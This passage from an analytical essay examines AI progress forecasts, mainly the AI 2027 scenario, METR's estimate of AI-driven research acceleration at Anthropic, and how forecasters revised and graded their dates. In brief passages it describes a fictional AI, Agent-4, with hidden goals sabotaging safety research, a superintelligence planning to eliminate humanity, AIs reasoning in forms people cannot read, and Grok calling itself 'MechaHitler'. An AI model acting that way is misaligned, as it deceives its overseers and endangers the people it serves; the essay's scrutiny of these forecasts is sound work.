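| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
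|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

The uplift barely changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If extra code is of little use on its own, researchers would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast, which would free most of their coding time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they would shift time towards it, so a smaller speed-up would be enough to produce the same amount of code.

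The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. In METR's 2025 trial, developers wrote more lines when they could use AI, by a factor somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6. Kwa used a middle value of 1.83, assumed that AI speeds up routine code more than important code, and got an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. People may also use AI to write programs that contribute little to research and that they wouldn't have written by hand. But AI probably helps with some work besides coding. Kwa settled on an uplift of about 2.5, though some of his colleagues at METR disagreed.

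These figures are compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short" of doubling its overall pace. By Greenblatt's formula, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. If larger training runs account for half of all progress and keep growing at the same rate, AI progress as a whole is only about 1.4 times as fast.

Staff give much higher estimates. The spring survey at Anthropic produced an uplift of 4, and by November informal reports had reached about 12, according to Cotra. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found its staff survey of little use as evidence, because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. METR's earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers are hard to get.

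### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Researchers can also measure acceleration without estimating uplift, by comparing how fast a company's models improve now with how fast they used to. METR did this at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the arrangement. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, interviewed about fifteen employees, and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that METR could not freely examine internal systems or unreleased models.

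The main measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analytical choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that Anthropic might tune its models less closely to benchmarks than other companies.

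A faster pace could have many causes. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the current acceleration, and thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but called this judgement substantially uncertain.

Readers can't examine the reasons for that guess because Anthropic redacted them, along with most of METR's other key evidence, on the grounds that they could help other AI developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Full publication would therefore not have settled the question.

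Anthropic was more cautious in public than in private. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the company said in its August risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, though it thought this more likely too high than too low. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

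### From METR's estimate to superhuman researchers in 2027

If scores are growing 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI-driven acceleration is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues also arrived at 1.7, which put the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario on this measure. Even Kokotajlo, who made the most aggressive of their three August forecasts, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

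The same arithmetic gives 1.4 at the bottom of METR's interval and 2.4 at the top. Using the estimate for all developers gives 1.3, which would have been far less surprising.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the new figure into a date for SAR:

| Method | What it assumes | SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Research taste | AI progress continues at its recent pace, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
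| Staff-reported uplift | Reported uplift keeps growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |
| Automation levels | AI takes over Anthropic's research tasks at the recent rate | Late 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each further point of capability adds more uplift than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's simple model | Better software alone sets off runaway progress | During 2027 |
| Filtered AI Futures Model | Only runs with an acceleration of 1.7 in November 2026 count | February 2027 |

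The two dates for research taste depend on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty in its inputs. The two dates for uplift per ECI point depend on how much automation there was a year earlier. The date is December if the staff's reports are accurate. It is July if AI was making no meaningful difference a year earlier, because its contribution must have grown faster to reach the present level.

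Most of these methods leave out further feedback, so they could forecast progress that is too slow, but the filtered model includes it. Lifland and colleagues kept the model's existing settings and discarded every simulated run that did not match the acceleration implied by METR's report. In the remaining runs, AI usually has better research taste today, which is one reason their median date is so early. Also requiring the runs to match an acceleration of only 1.2 in May 2026 makes the median date later, because it excludes many of the runs in which AI's contribution grows fastest.

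Filtering treats 1.7 as a fact, even though METR was very unsure of its estimate. Suppose a forecaster gave a 4% chance to an acceleration of at least 1.7, and thought METR would report one 80% of the time if it was real and 10% of the time if it was not. Seeing the report should raise the forecaster's probability to 25%. If METR would report an acceleration that was not real only 2% of the time, the probability should rise to 63%. The size of the revision therefore depends on how much the forecaster trusts METR's assessment, and the best evidence for that assessment is not public.

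The forecaster's starting probability may also have been too low. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 during 2026. Mowshowitz, who was less surprised by the result than by other people's surprise at it, points out that Anthropic had estimated at least 1.5 in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks before METR's report.

The agreement between the six dates is weaker evidence than it would be if the methods used independent data. Several use figures from the same company over the same year, and some use the same staff surveys. If Anthropic's index exaggerates the company's recent progress, several of the dates are too early for the same reason.

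### One company and one year

The record of faster progress is short. In AECI figures published in April 2026, Anthropic estimated that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast as before if the faster period began with Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.3 times as fast if it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later. Mythos Preview was almost six points above the old trend, but the later Opus 4.7 was only about one point above it, so Mythos Preview looked like a single exceptional model rather than part of a lasting change.

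The data since then are better. Opus 4.7 was never Anthropic's strongest model, so its results are weak evidence about the frontier. Mowshowitz notes that adding the recent unreleased models weakens the case for a one-time jump and raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. But outsiders can't test those models.

Progress can also speed up for reasons unrelated to AI's help with research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought an immediate jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The arrival of reasoning models might explain part of the later acceleration, even though METR's baseline includes the first of them, because the baseline averages the slower months before they arrived with the faster months after.

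The secrecy is less troubling because Anthropic did not seem eager to exaggerate. Its public statement in August was more modest than its private estimate. METR also published a conclusion that many of its own staff had not expected. Neither fact shows that the 80% guess is right, and that guess is the part of the assessment that most needs outside checking.

The uplift estimates offer a partial check. By Cotra's reasoning, doubling the pace of progress in October required an uplift of 4 to 10, whereas Kwa's central estimate for the second quarter was 2.5. Uplift would rise from 2.5 to 4 in the intervening five or six months if the part above 1 doubled once, which is the rate Kokotajlo assumed. To reach 10, that part would have to double about every two months. This would be very fast, but it matches the uncorrected staff surveys. Anthropic's code output per person had also risen, from 2.5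 times the old level in late 2025 to 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. METR's result therefore fits the earlier estimates if uplift has grown at least as fast as Kokotajlo assumed.

It is harder to say whether the speed-up will keep growing. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks, so readers cannot tell which ones METR considered.

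### Tests of open-ended research

Agents do much worse when research calls for judgement. In METR's November 2026 tests, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, Newsroom America reported.

According to *METR*, an online reference page about the organisation, METR had seen the earlier Mythos Preview rediscover four of the five key insights in an unpublished machine-learning task, compared with two for Opus 4.6. An experienced engineer would have needed several days to a week to think of those ideas, build them and test them. But the model judged the quality of its ideas poorly, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions.

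None of this contradicts an acceleration of 1.7, because people can choose the experiments while AI writes code, runs tests and looks for faults. In the AI 2027 story, superhuman coding makes algorithmic progress four times as fast before AI takes over most of the research. If algorithms and computing power each supply half of progress, and computing power grows as before, overall progress is 2.5 times as fast. The tests are also small, and companies can give their own models far more computing power than outside evaluators can afford. There is also some evidence of better judgement. Brendan Halstead, one of the AI Futures forecasters, cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with verifiable answers.

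The failures matter more for SAR, which requires good research taste. The research-taste method assumes that taste will keep improving with general capability, which AECI measures mostly through well-specified tasks. If AI's judgement on open-ended questions is improving more slowly than its scores on those tasks, someone who accepts the figure of 1.7 could still expect SAR well after 2027.

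## Turning a forecast into a detailed story

A forecast that AI will take over coding in 2028 leaves open which company will own the system, what its rivals will do, and whether a government will step in. AI 2027 works through such questions in order, and its authors have described their method in some detail.

### How the authors wrote AI 2027

Lifland produced a first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo. Larsen joined about six months later, and Dean worked on the forecasts of computing power and security. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the first period, up to mid-2025, then the period that would follow from it, and so on until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped that version and wrote another. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play companies and governments and decide how to respond to events. More than 100 people commented on the work.

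The authors had only some of the numbers before they wrote the story. Lifland told AXRP that the forecast of computing power was ready early and was used directly. For the AI's goals, the authors listed several hypotheses and used the one they thought most likely. The forecasts of dates came late, when moving the story by a year would have taken a lot of work. They influenced the spacing between milestones, but otherwise mainly explained the authors' reasoning. The year itself came from Kokotajlo's judgement, so the bugs titotal found in the timelines model weakened the published argument for the date but not the judgement it was originally based on.

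Always choosing the most likely next step makes a story too calm. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month of some extraordinary event. In any single month, no such event is likely, but over the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 the chance of at least one is 63%. Lifland said the authors tried to allow for this and probably should have included more strange events, although critics would then have pointed out how unlikely each one was.

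In *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" for the same reason. Harms compares it to planning a building project by imagining each stage going normally, which usually gives a completion date that is too early.

The authors wrote the race ending first. They then wanted to show how things might go well from roughly the same starting point, and they worried that a single ending would make them look too certain. For a while they tried to write a slowdown that would still succeed if making AI safe took much longer than two or three months. They could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it believable, so the published slowdown ending depends partly on luck. Writing the story in detail was useful because it exposed this problem, which they would not have found by extrapolating trends.

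### What a story adds to a date

Writing out the steps forces the author to make them fit together, and it raises questions that a date for superintelligence alone would not. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked why an AI that is superintelligent by December 2027 waits until 2030 to get rid of humanity. Lifland answered that it is waiting for factories and power plants that can run without people, but admitted that the authors had not thought much about the exact timing.

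A detailed story also lets critics point to the specific steps they dispute. Harms went through AI 2027 month by month and accepted much of it, but expected the leading companies to stay nearly level with each other. Harms's reasons were that companies need to release models to attract staff and investors, and that researchers spread ideas when they change jobs or talk at parties. If Harms is right, superhuman coding might arrive only slightly later than in the story, but no company would have a secret lead of several months to use for safety work.

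Intermediate events let the forecaster check the scenario before its final date. Lifland and colleagues describe how Kokotajlo does this. He waits a while, checks whether events are roughly on course, estimates how fast they are moving compared with the story, and adjusts his remaining dates. This works only if the world is following a similar path at a different speed, because a single change in speed can't account for a different path.

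### The objection from conjunction

Adding a detail to a story never makes the story more probable, and usually makes it less probable. If ten independent steps each have an 80% chance of happening, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

People often judge a story more likely when it has more detail. In one experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described Linda, a former philosophy student concerned with social justice. Most participants thought she was more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

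In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, the AI critic Gary Marcus mentions the Linda problem and then estimates the probability of the scenario's “race” ending. He supposes that this ending requires eight things to happen and gives each a 5% chance, which he considers generous. Multiplying these gives about 4 in 100 billion, which he says is far lower than the chance of an asteroid hitting him.

Marcus assumed for simplicity that the eight were independent, and his tiny result depends on this. The general rule is

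P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier steps)

In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 because it is so capable, and the American government gets involved for much the same reason. Both events are far more likely once such an AI exists. If the first of Marcus's steps has a 5% chance, and each of the other seven has a 60% chance given the steps before it, the chance of all eight is about 1 in 700, which is still small but 36 million times his figure.

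Correlation has a similar effect on the ten steps at 80%. Suppose there is a 75% chance that AI research is easy to automate, in which case each step has a 98% chance of happening. There is a 25% chance that it is hard, in which case each step has a 26% chance. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of all ten is now 61%. If the steps always happened or failed together, it would be 80%. If one success made another less likely, the chance of all ten could fall below 11%.

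There is some reason to think the steps in AI 2027 are correlated. The first long shot Marcus named was reliable agents that truly advance AI research by the end of 2025. By October 2026, METR thought AI was responsible for most of a large acceleration at Anthropic, although its agents still had obvious weaknesses. Most people would take this as a reason to raise the odds of the later steps at least a little, which it would not be if the steps were independent.

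Forecasters have argued about this kind of multiplication before. In 2015 the statistician Nate Silver divided Donald Trump's path to the Republican nomination into six stages and gave him a 50% chance at each, for a total of about 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky used this example to describe a "multiple-stage fallacy", in which people split an event into many stages, fail to raise the probability of later stages on the assumption that earlier ones succeeded, and overlook other routes to the same result.

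A commenter in the forum discussion of *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* replied that two examples were too few to establish a fallacy. Businesses often multiply the rates at which customers pass from one stage of a sale to the next, with fairly good results. But businesses can measure each rate among the customers who completed the previous stage, and nobody can do that for the steps towards superintelligence.

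Readers can judge a scenario better if they separate the details its conclusion needs from those the author merely had to fill in. Lifland recalled giving only about a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs develop in the story. Different goals could lead to the same takeover, so that low figure doesn't make a takeover much less likely. The race ending, however, depends on the AIs killing all humans. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would do so at less than 50%, and says many of the authors were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario. Even a reader who accepts everything up to the takeover should therefore cut the probability of that ending roughly in half. Marcus is right that a gripping story makes such adjustments easy to overlook.

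### Why an improbable scenario can still be useful

Kokotajlo and colleagues call their task impossible and compare it to predicting how a third world war would go. They point out that the American military still plays out conflicts over Taiwan. Officers use these games to find problems that could arise in many different wars, such as running short of a certain missile in the second week, even though they don't expect a real war to follow the game.

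Governments prepare for a Taiwan crisis or a major terrorist attack even if they consider it unlikely, because the consequences would be severe and preparation takes time. Sarma and colleagues recommend using AI forecasts for the same kind of preparation. They suggest deciding in advance which observations should change a plan, such as AI completing weeks-long software projects on its own or automating more than half of AI research.

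The comparison is limited because military planners can play the same conflict many times with different decisions, whereas most readers of AI 2027 saw one path with a fork near the end. The tabletop exercises explored other paths, but readers did not see them. The authors offered prizes for alternative scenarios, but Lifland was disappointed by how few good ones appeared.

The team's later scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, describes an internationally agreed slowdown. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives this scenario, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. The low probability doesn't undermine the scenario's purpose, which is to work out what such an agreement would require, including how countries could check on one another.

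### The title, the style and the numbers

The title names the authors' most likely year, which was earlier than their medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved from 2027 to 2028 two months before publication, and Lifland's was 2031.

Lifland told AXRP that the title made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He still thought many readers had moved in the right direction, towards believing AGI could come soon. Harms had warned at the time that people would later call the scenario too fast, and wished the authors had predicted this more visibly themselves.

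AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists errors in articles that the Guardian, the Independent and others ran after the group published its next model. Some implied that AI 2027's authors had been confident about 2027. Several exaggerated the change by comparing the old most likely year with the new medians. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but the delay looked like three and a half years when measured from 2027. Reporters also attributed Lifland's later dates to Kokotajlo, because the model's website showed Lifland's settings first.

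The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians prominently, and it changed the website to show Kokotajlo's settings. The journalists did make mistakes, but a sentence giving the medians at the top of the scenario might have prevented some of them, and would have taken far less work than moving the story to 2028.

Marcus complains that the thriller style of AI 2027 keeps readers from noticing gaps in the argument. Just when a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the scene moves to a presidential briefing where officials already accept that it works. He also says the scenario makes each agent better than the last without really explaining how the company built it. AI 2027 does mention mechanisms, such as AIs that reason in a form people can't read, but it doesn't explain how engineers would make them work.

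Forecasters can hardly describe a future invention in full, since anyone who could do so could start building it now. They have to rely on trends instead, so the evidence for Agent-3 is in the supplements rather than the story. Marcus himself called the timelines supplement thoughtful and thought it made a decent case that superhuman coding *might* arrive by 2027, but he objected that readers of the main text would come away believing much more than that.

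The story is deliberately vivid. Lifland said that a scenario feels more real and pressing than an abstract argument, and that people are more likely to finish reading it. Those are good reasons to write one, but how real a scenario feels is not evidence that its events will happen.

The precise numbers cause a similar problem. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain that claims about the future are often frustratingly vague, so they tried to be as concrete and quantitative as possible, which makes their mistakes easier to catch. But the numbers all look equally exact, even though the figures for computing power extend a long record, the fifty-fold speed-up from Agent-4 rests mostly on judgement, and the 6–4 committee vote is invented. Saying where each number comes from would keep the benefit of precision and make it much less misleading.

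### Whether organisations set the pace

AI might improve as quickly as the story predicts and still change the world slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue this in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, both of which had large effects. They distinguish four stages: inventing AI methods, developing products, adopting those products, and making the wider changes in organisations and laws that make them valuable. Different factors limit the speed of each stage, and they expect the full economic effects to take decades.

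Factories took a long time to benefit from electricity because owners first put electric motors into buildings designed around a central steam engine. The large gains came after they rearranged the machines and the work. In slides on the World Bank's website, Narayanan cites a finding that 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. He also argues that AI can no longer learn enough from the internet and must now learn by doing. If so, slow adoption would hold back the technology, as it did with self-driving cars, which needed years on real roads to improve.

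AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies that the most aggressive users will set the pace, not the most cautious. Hospitals were slow to adopt AI tools for detecting sepsis, but in one study 76% of doctors were using ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their institutions. The users who matter most in AI 2027, however, are the AI companies, followed by the government and the military. AI companies are skilled at using AI, face little regulation, and can use a new model before outsiders know about it.

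For the early milestones this reply is convincing. An Automated Coder only has to replace engineers at one leading company, so insurers and hospitals that still use old software would not delay it directly. Slow adoption could delay it indirectly by leaving AI companies short of money for computing power. But Lifland and colleagues estimate that the leading AI company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so customers have been quick to pay for better models, even if they have not reorganised their work around them.

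Learning by doing is a more serious problem for the forecast. *Lab vs. Life*, a commentary on the debate, notes that AI 2027's superintelligence develops in relative isolation in a laboratory, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor expect progress to come from repeated contact with real use. The AI Futures Project answers that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of occasional practice, so learning does not inherently require the huge amounts of experience that AI now needs. This example shows that faster learning is possible, but not that AI companies will achieve it by a particular year.

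Adoption matters much more from 2028 onwards, when robots in the story build factories that build more robots. The AI Futures Project agrees that industry has more barriers, but expects superintelligence to help overcome them, for instance by persuading officials to cut red tape. A forecaster who doubts this could keep the 2027 milestones and delay the robot economy by many years.

*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* also answers the point about AI companies, arguing that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when they develop it, even if AI began to improve itself. This argument works well for benefits such as new medicines, but less well for the main danger in AI 2027, where Agent-4 sabotages safety research while OpenBrain is its only user. A company that lets an AI run its research has already deployed it where it could do the most damage.

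The two sides have since moved closer together. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think that the speed of society's transformation will depend more on human and organisational change than on capabilities. For example, AI may discover drugs much faster, but clinical trials take years. They see this as a reason to investigate whether better testing methods and different regulation could shorten the trials, so they do not treat bottlenecks as fixed either.

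They also doubt that AI is close to automating research. Expert reviewers rejected the papers that agents produced in their first tests of open-ended research. They also see a widening gap between how well agents do this work and how well they do tasks that are easy to check. This objection concerns the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher, which the argument about adoption mostly doesn't address.

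### What the 2026 dates assume

In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues noticed that they had not been clear about what they were forecasting. Their supplementary material implied that they had allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down, but some of them had assumed no such slowdown. They decided to assume, for all their dates, that AI would progress as fast as is technically feasible.

To estimate the chance that a milestone will arrive by some date, a reader has to put the possibility of a slowdown back in. Suppose the chance is 60% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown is 30%. The overall chance is then 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10%, or 45%. Two people who agree about the technology could still arrive at different overall chances because they disagree about politics.

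"If nobody slows AI down" can also mean two things. Suppose fast and slow technical progress are equally likely, and governments would intervene in 60% of the fast cases but only 10% of the slow ones, because fast progress is more alarming. Among the cases where governments don't intervene, progress is fast in about 31%. If we instead assume that governments never intervene, progress is fast in 50% of all cases. The phrase "technically feasible" suggests that Lifland and colleagues mean the second.

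The forecasters want their own assumption to turn out false. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that they were calling for an international deal, including a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. If governments agreed to one and no Automated Coder appeared by 2030, the forecast would be neither confirmed nor refuted, because its condition would not have been met.

Forecasts of what would happen under different choices are more useful to people who can affect the outcome. Sarma and colleagues recommend them because officials can't learn much from a 20% chance of some event about whether a given policy would change it. The AI Futures Model now supports some forecasts of this kind. It explicitly simulates the training of the leading model, so users can estimate how much a limit on computing power would delay later milestones.

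Forecasters could use the condition to excuse missed dates, though, because they can always point to some regulation, lawsuit or cautious company decision, and "as fast as is technically feasible" is too vague to determine which of these count. They can prevent this by naming the exceptions in advance, such as a law or treaty that limits the computing power used for training. Even then, a slowdown would excuse only missed predictions for dates after it began.

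## Scoring the forecasts against events and against other forecasters

A forecaster can score a scenario long before its final date if it includes claims with earlier dates. The forecaster lists the claims whose dates have passed, works out how fast events have moved compared with the scenario on each, and combines the results. AI 2027 suits this method because it gives figures for benchmark scores, revenue, computing power and AI's effect on research.

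### The first grading of AI 2027

The authors express each result as a pace. If a quantity takes eight months to reach some level in the story and ten months in reality, the pace is 8/10, or 80%. For example, the leading company in AI 2027 was worth $500 billion by June 2025. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out in April and $500 billion in October. OpenAI took about six months to make a gain that took two or three in the story, so the pace was between a third and a half.

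Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found very different results for different quantities:

| Quantity | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified score, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Pace of 100% | Pace of 104% or 66% |
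| Computing power | Pace of 100% | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI | Pace of 100% | Well behind |

The time horizon has two scores because there were two predictions. Horizons grew slightly faster than in a typical run of the April 2025 model that reaches a superhuman coder in March 2027. They grew only two thirds as fast as the curve on the scenario's website, which contained a bug. Most readers had seen only that curve, so they could reasonably hold the authors to the lower score.

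The score for AI's help with research is very low because the authors decided after publication that AI had been helping less in early 2025 than they had thought. Their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their old estimate for April, so the calculated pace is very slow. AI's help may still have grown about as quickly as they expected, but from a lower starting point.

### How the average changes the date

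Seven of the 15 numerical predictions concerned computing power. Across all 15, the mean pace was 75% and the median was 84%. Lifland and Kokotajlo preferred to average within each category and then across categories. This gave 58–66%, and they announced a pace of roughly 65%.

A simplified example shows why the two methods differ. Suppose all seven predictions about computing power are exactly on pace (100%), and the other eight, split evenly among four other categories, are at 50%. The mean of the 15 predictions is 73%, but the mean of the five categories is 60%.

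The authors' reason for using categories was that they were mostly unsure how capable AI would become with a given amount of computing power, not how much computing power companies would have. That seems right for a forecast of capabilities. Still, the choice matters a great deal to anyone who turns the pace into a date. In the story, the superhuman coder arrives about 23 months after publication, and dividing 23 months by the pace gives these dates:

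| Pace | Where it comes from | Superhuman coder |
|---|---|---|
| 58% | February, lowest average of categories | Summer 2028 |
| 65% | February, announced figure | March 2028 |
| 75% | February, mean of all predictions | Autumn 2027 |
| 84% | February, median of all predictions | Summer 2027 |

One set of results thus supports dates a year apart. The calculation also assumes that the whole story stretches evenly, which the authors doubted because they expected growth in computing power and research staff to slow. At a pace of 65%, AI would go from fully automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029 if the story stretched evenly. The authors used their newer model to account for the slowdown and moved this period to mid-2028 through mid-2030.

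### Later grades, and who gave them

In July 2026 the authors added a note that new data pointed to a pace of about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project put it at 70–90%, depending on which measures were used and how they were averaged. The group calculated that at 75%, the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027, a little earlier than the corresponding date for the superhuman coder, a harder milestone.

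The group had also changed its method by August, dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the predictions about computing power for late 2025. Dropping old predictions makes sense for estimating the current pace, but the score no longer covers the whole forecast. For instance, it excludes the large miss on SWE-bench. Part of the rise since February may therefore come from the new method rather than from faster progress.

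The authors wrote the predictions, chose which ones to count and estimated some of the outcomes themselves, so they could have scored themselves generously. They don't seem to have done so. In February they reported a pace of 65% when they could have defended 84%, and they published a spreadsheet that lets others recalculate the score. An outsider's assessment in autumn 2025 was more generous. *Checking in on AI-2027* put reality about one month behind the scenario six months after publication, which is a pace of roughly 83%.

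Grading claims without numbers takes more judgement. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded as correct their prediction that personal-assistant agents would struggle to find many users while coding agents took off. They had expected OpenBrain's rivals to be three to nine months behind, but found the top American companies within about two months of one another. They were unsure how to grade their prediction that, unless users prompted it to, AI would no longer misbehave in public as badly as it had in 2023 and 2024. In July 2025 Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had called itself "MechaHitler", partly because of what users wrote.

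The story's chapter for mid-2026 was less accurate. In it, China merges its AI projects and prioritizes acquiring computing power, but the AI Futures Project saw no sign of this. American companies also had not reached the level of security described in the story. The story's six-month gap between Chinese and American models was about right.

A reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* pointed out that nobody can grade a claim that a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. Both endings of AI 2027 depend on Agent-4's hidden goals, so the grading does not test one of the most important parts of the story.

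### How the team's dates have moved

The team has revised its dates several times since publication. Each cell in this table gives Kokotajlo's median first and Lifland's second, except in the last row, which covers the whole group. In its records, the team uses "AGI" to mean TED-AI.

| Forecast made | Automated Coder | SAR | TED-AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | | | 2028 / 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | | | End of 2029 / 2033 |
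| November 2025 | | | 2030 / 2035 |
| January 2026 | Late 2029 / early 2032 | | December 2030 / January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 / mid-2030 | | About mid-2029 / about mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 / January 2030 | End of 2028 / not stated | |
| November 2026 | | Probably during 2027 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |

Only dates in the same column can be compared fairly. Comparing Kokotajlo's TED-AI date of December 2030 with the group's SAR date of 2027 would overstate how much his forecast changed.

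According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland moved to later dates in 2025 because of corrections to the timelines model, METR's finding that AI had slowed developers down, and early results from the new model. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues cited faster growth in time horizons as their main reason for moving back to earlier dates. They also gave some weight to researchers at AI companies who kept predicting, in public and in private, that AI would soon automate research. METR's assessment of Anthropic was the biggest influence in November.

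A revised median is still an opinion, so it can't settle whether AGI will arrive soon. Marcus treated the later dates as settling it in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term and that even Kokotajlo now agreed it probably would not come this decade. But before the end of 2026, the forecasters who had revised their dates were giving TED-AI a substantial chance of arriving before 2028.

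### Responsive or too sensitive

Frequent revisions to a forecast are a fault only if they are predictable, because a forecaster who expects to give a later date next month should give that date now.

The one harmless exception is an event with the same chance of happening every month, because its median is always the same distance ahead and so moves one month later with each month that passes. This could account for at most nine months of the two and a half years by which Kokotajlo's TED-AI median moved between April 2025 and January 2026. The rest came from new evidence and second thoughts. In 2025 the team's revisions were all towards later dates, and in 2026 they were all towards earlier ones. Successive revisions in the same direction suggest that each reflected only part of what the evidence implied, though there have been too few revisions to be sure.

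The dates are also very sensitive to small changes in the inputs. With 10.7 doublings left in April 2026, shortening Kokotajlo's doubling time from five and a half months to four brings his Automated Coder date forward by 16 months. METR's own interval for the doubling time since 2023 is almost two months wide, so a forecaster can move a date by more than a year and still be using a reasonable estimate.

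The published ranges make the swings look less erratic. In August, Lifland and colleagues gave these dates for the Automated Coder:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Moving the median by a year or two hardly matters when a forecast's range spans several decades, but it would matter more for Kokotajlo's forecast because his range is much narrower.

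The November revision is harder to judge. Less than three months earlier, forecasts had given the acceleration implied by METR's report less than a 4% chance. Lifland and colleagues thought a fault in their model was a more likely explanation than chance, but they looked for one and reached no firm conclusion. Until they find it, there is less reason to trust the model's dates, including the early ones it gives when they keep only the runs that match METR's figure. Their simpler extrapolations, which pointed to dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028, don't have this problem.

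In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought the team had moved in the right direction but put the chance of SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He asked forecasters, "Are you this sensitive to the exact set of points on the AECI graph?" He mainly complained that they should have made many of these changes months earlier.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) thought people were now changing their forecasts too fast, despite having largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier explainer. METR's report is about AI automating AI research and contains no evidence about the next step, from SAR to TED-AI. Many people who expect late dates doubt that step because AI may need data from other fields that is slow to collect. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of the acceleration, in which case AI explains less of it.

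Tadepalli's first argument seems right. Evidence of faster AI research justifies a large revision for SAR and a smaller one for TED-AI, and the difference depends on how closely a forecaster thinks the two are linked. A 50% chance of TED-AI arriving before 2028 is also close to Kokotajlo's April 2025 forecast, so a reader who had kept that forecast and ignored every later update would hold nearly the same view.

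### What other forecasters got wrong

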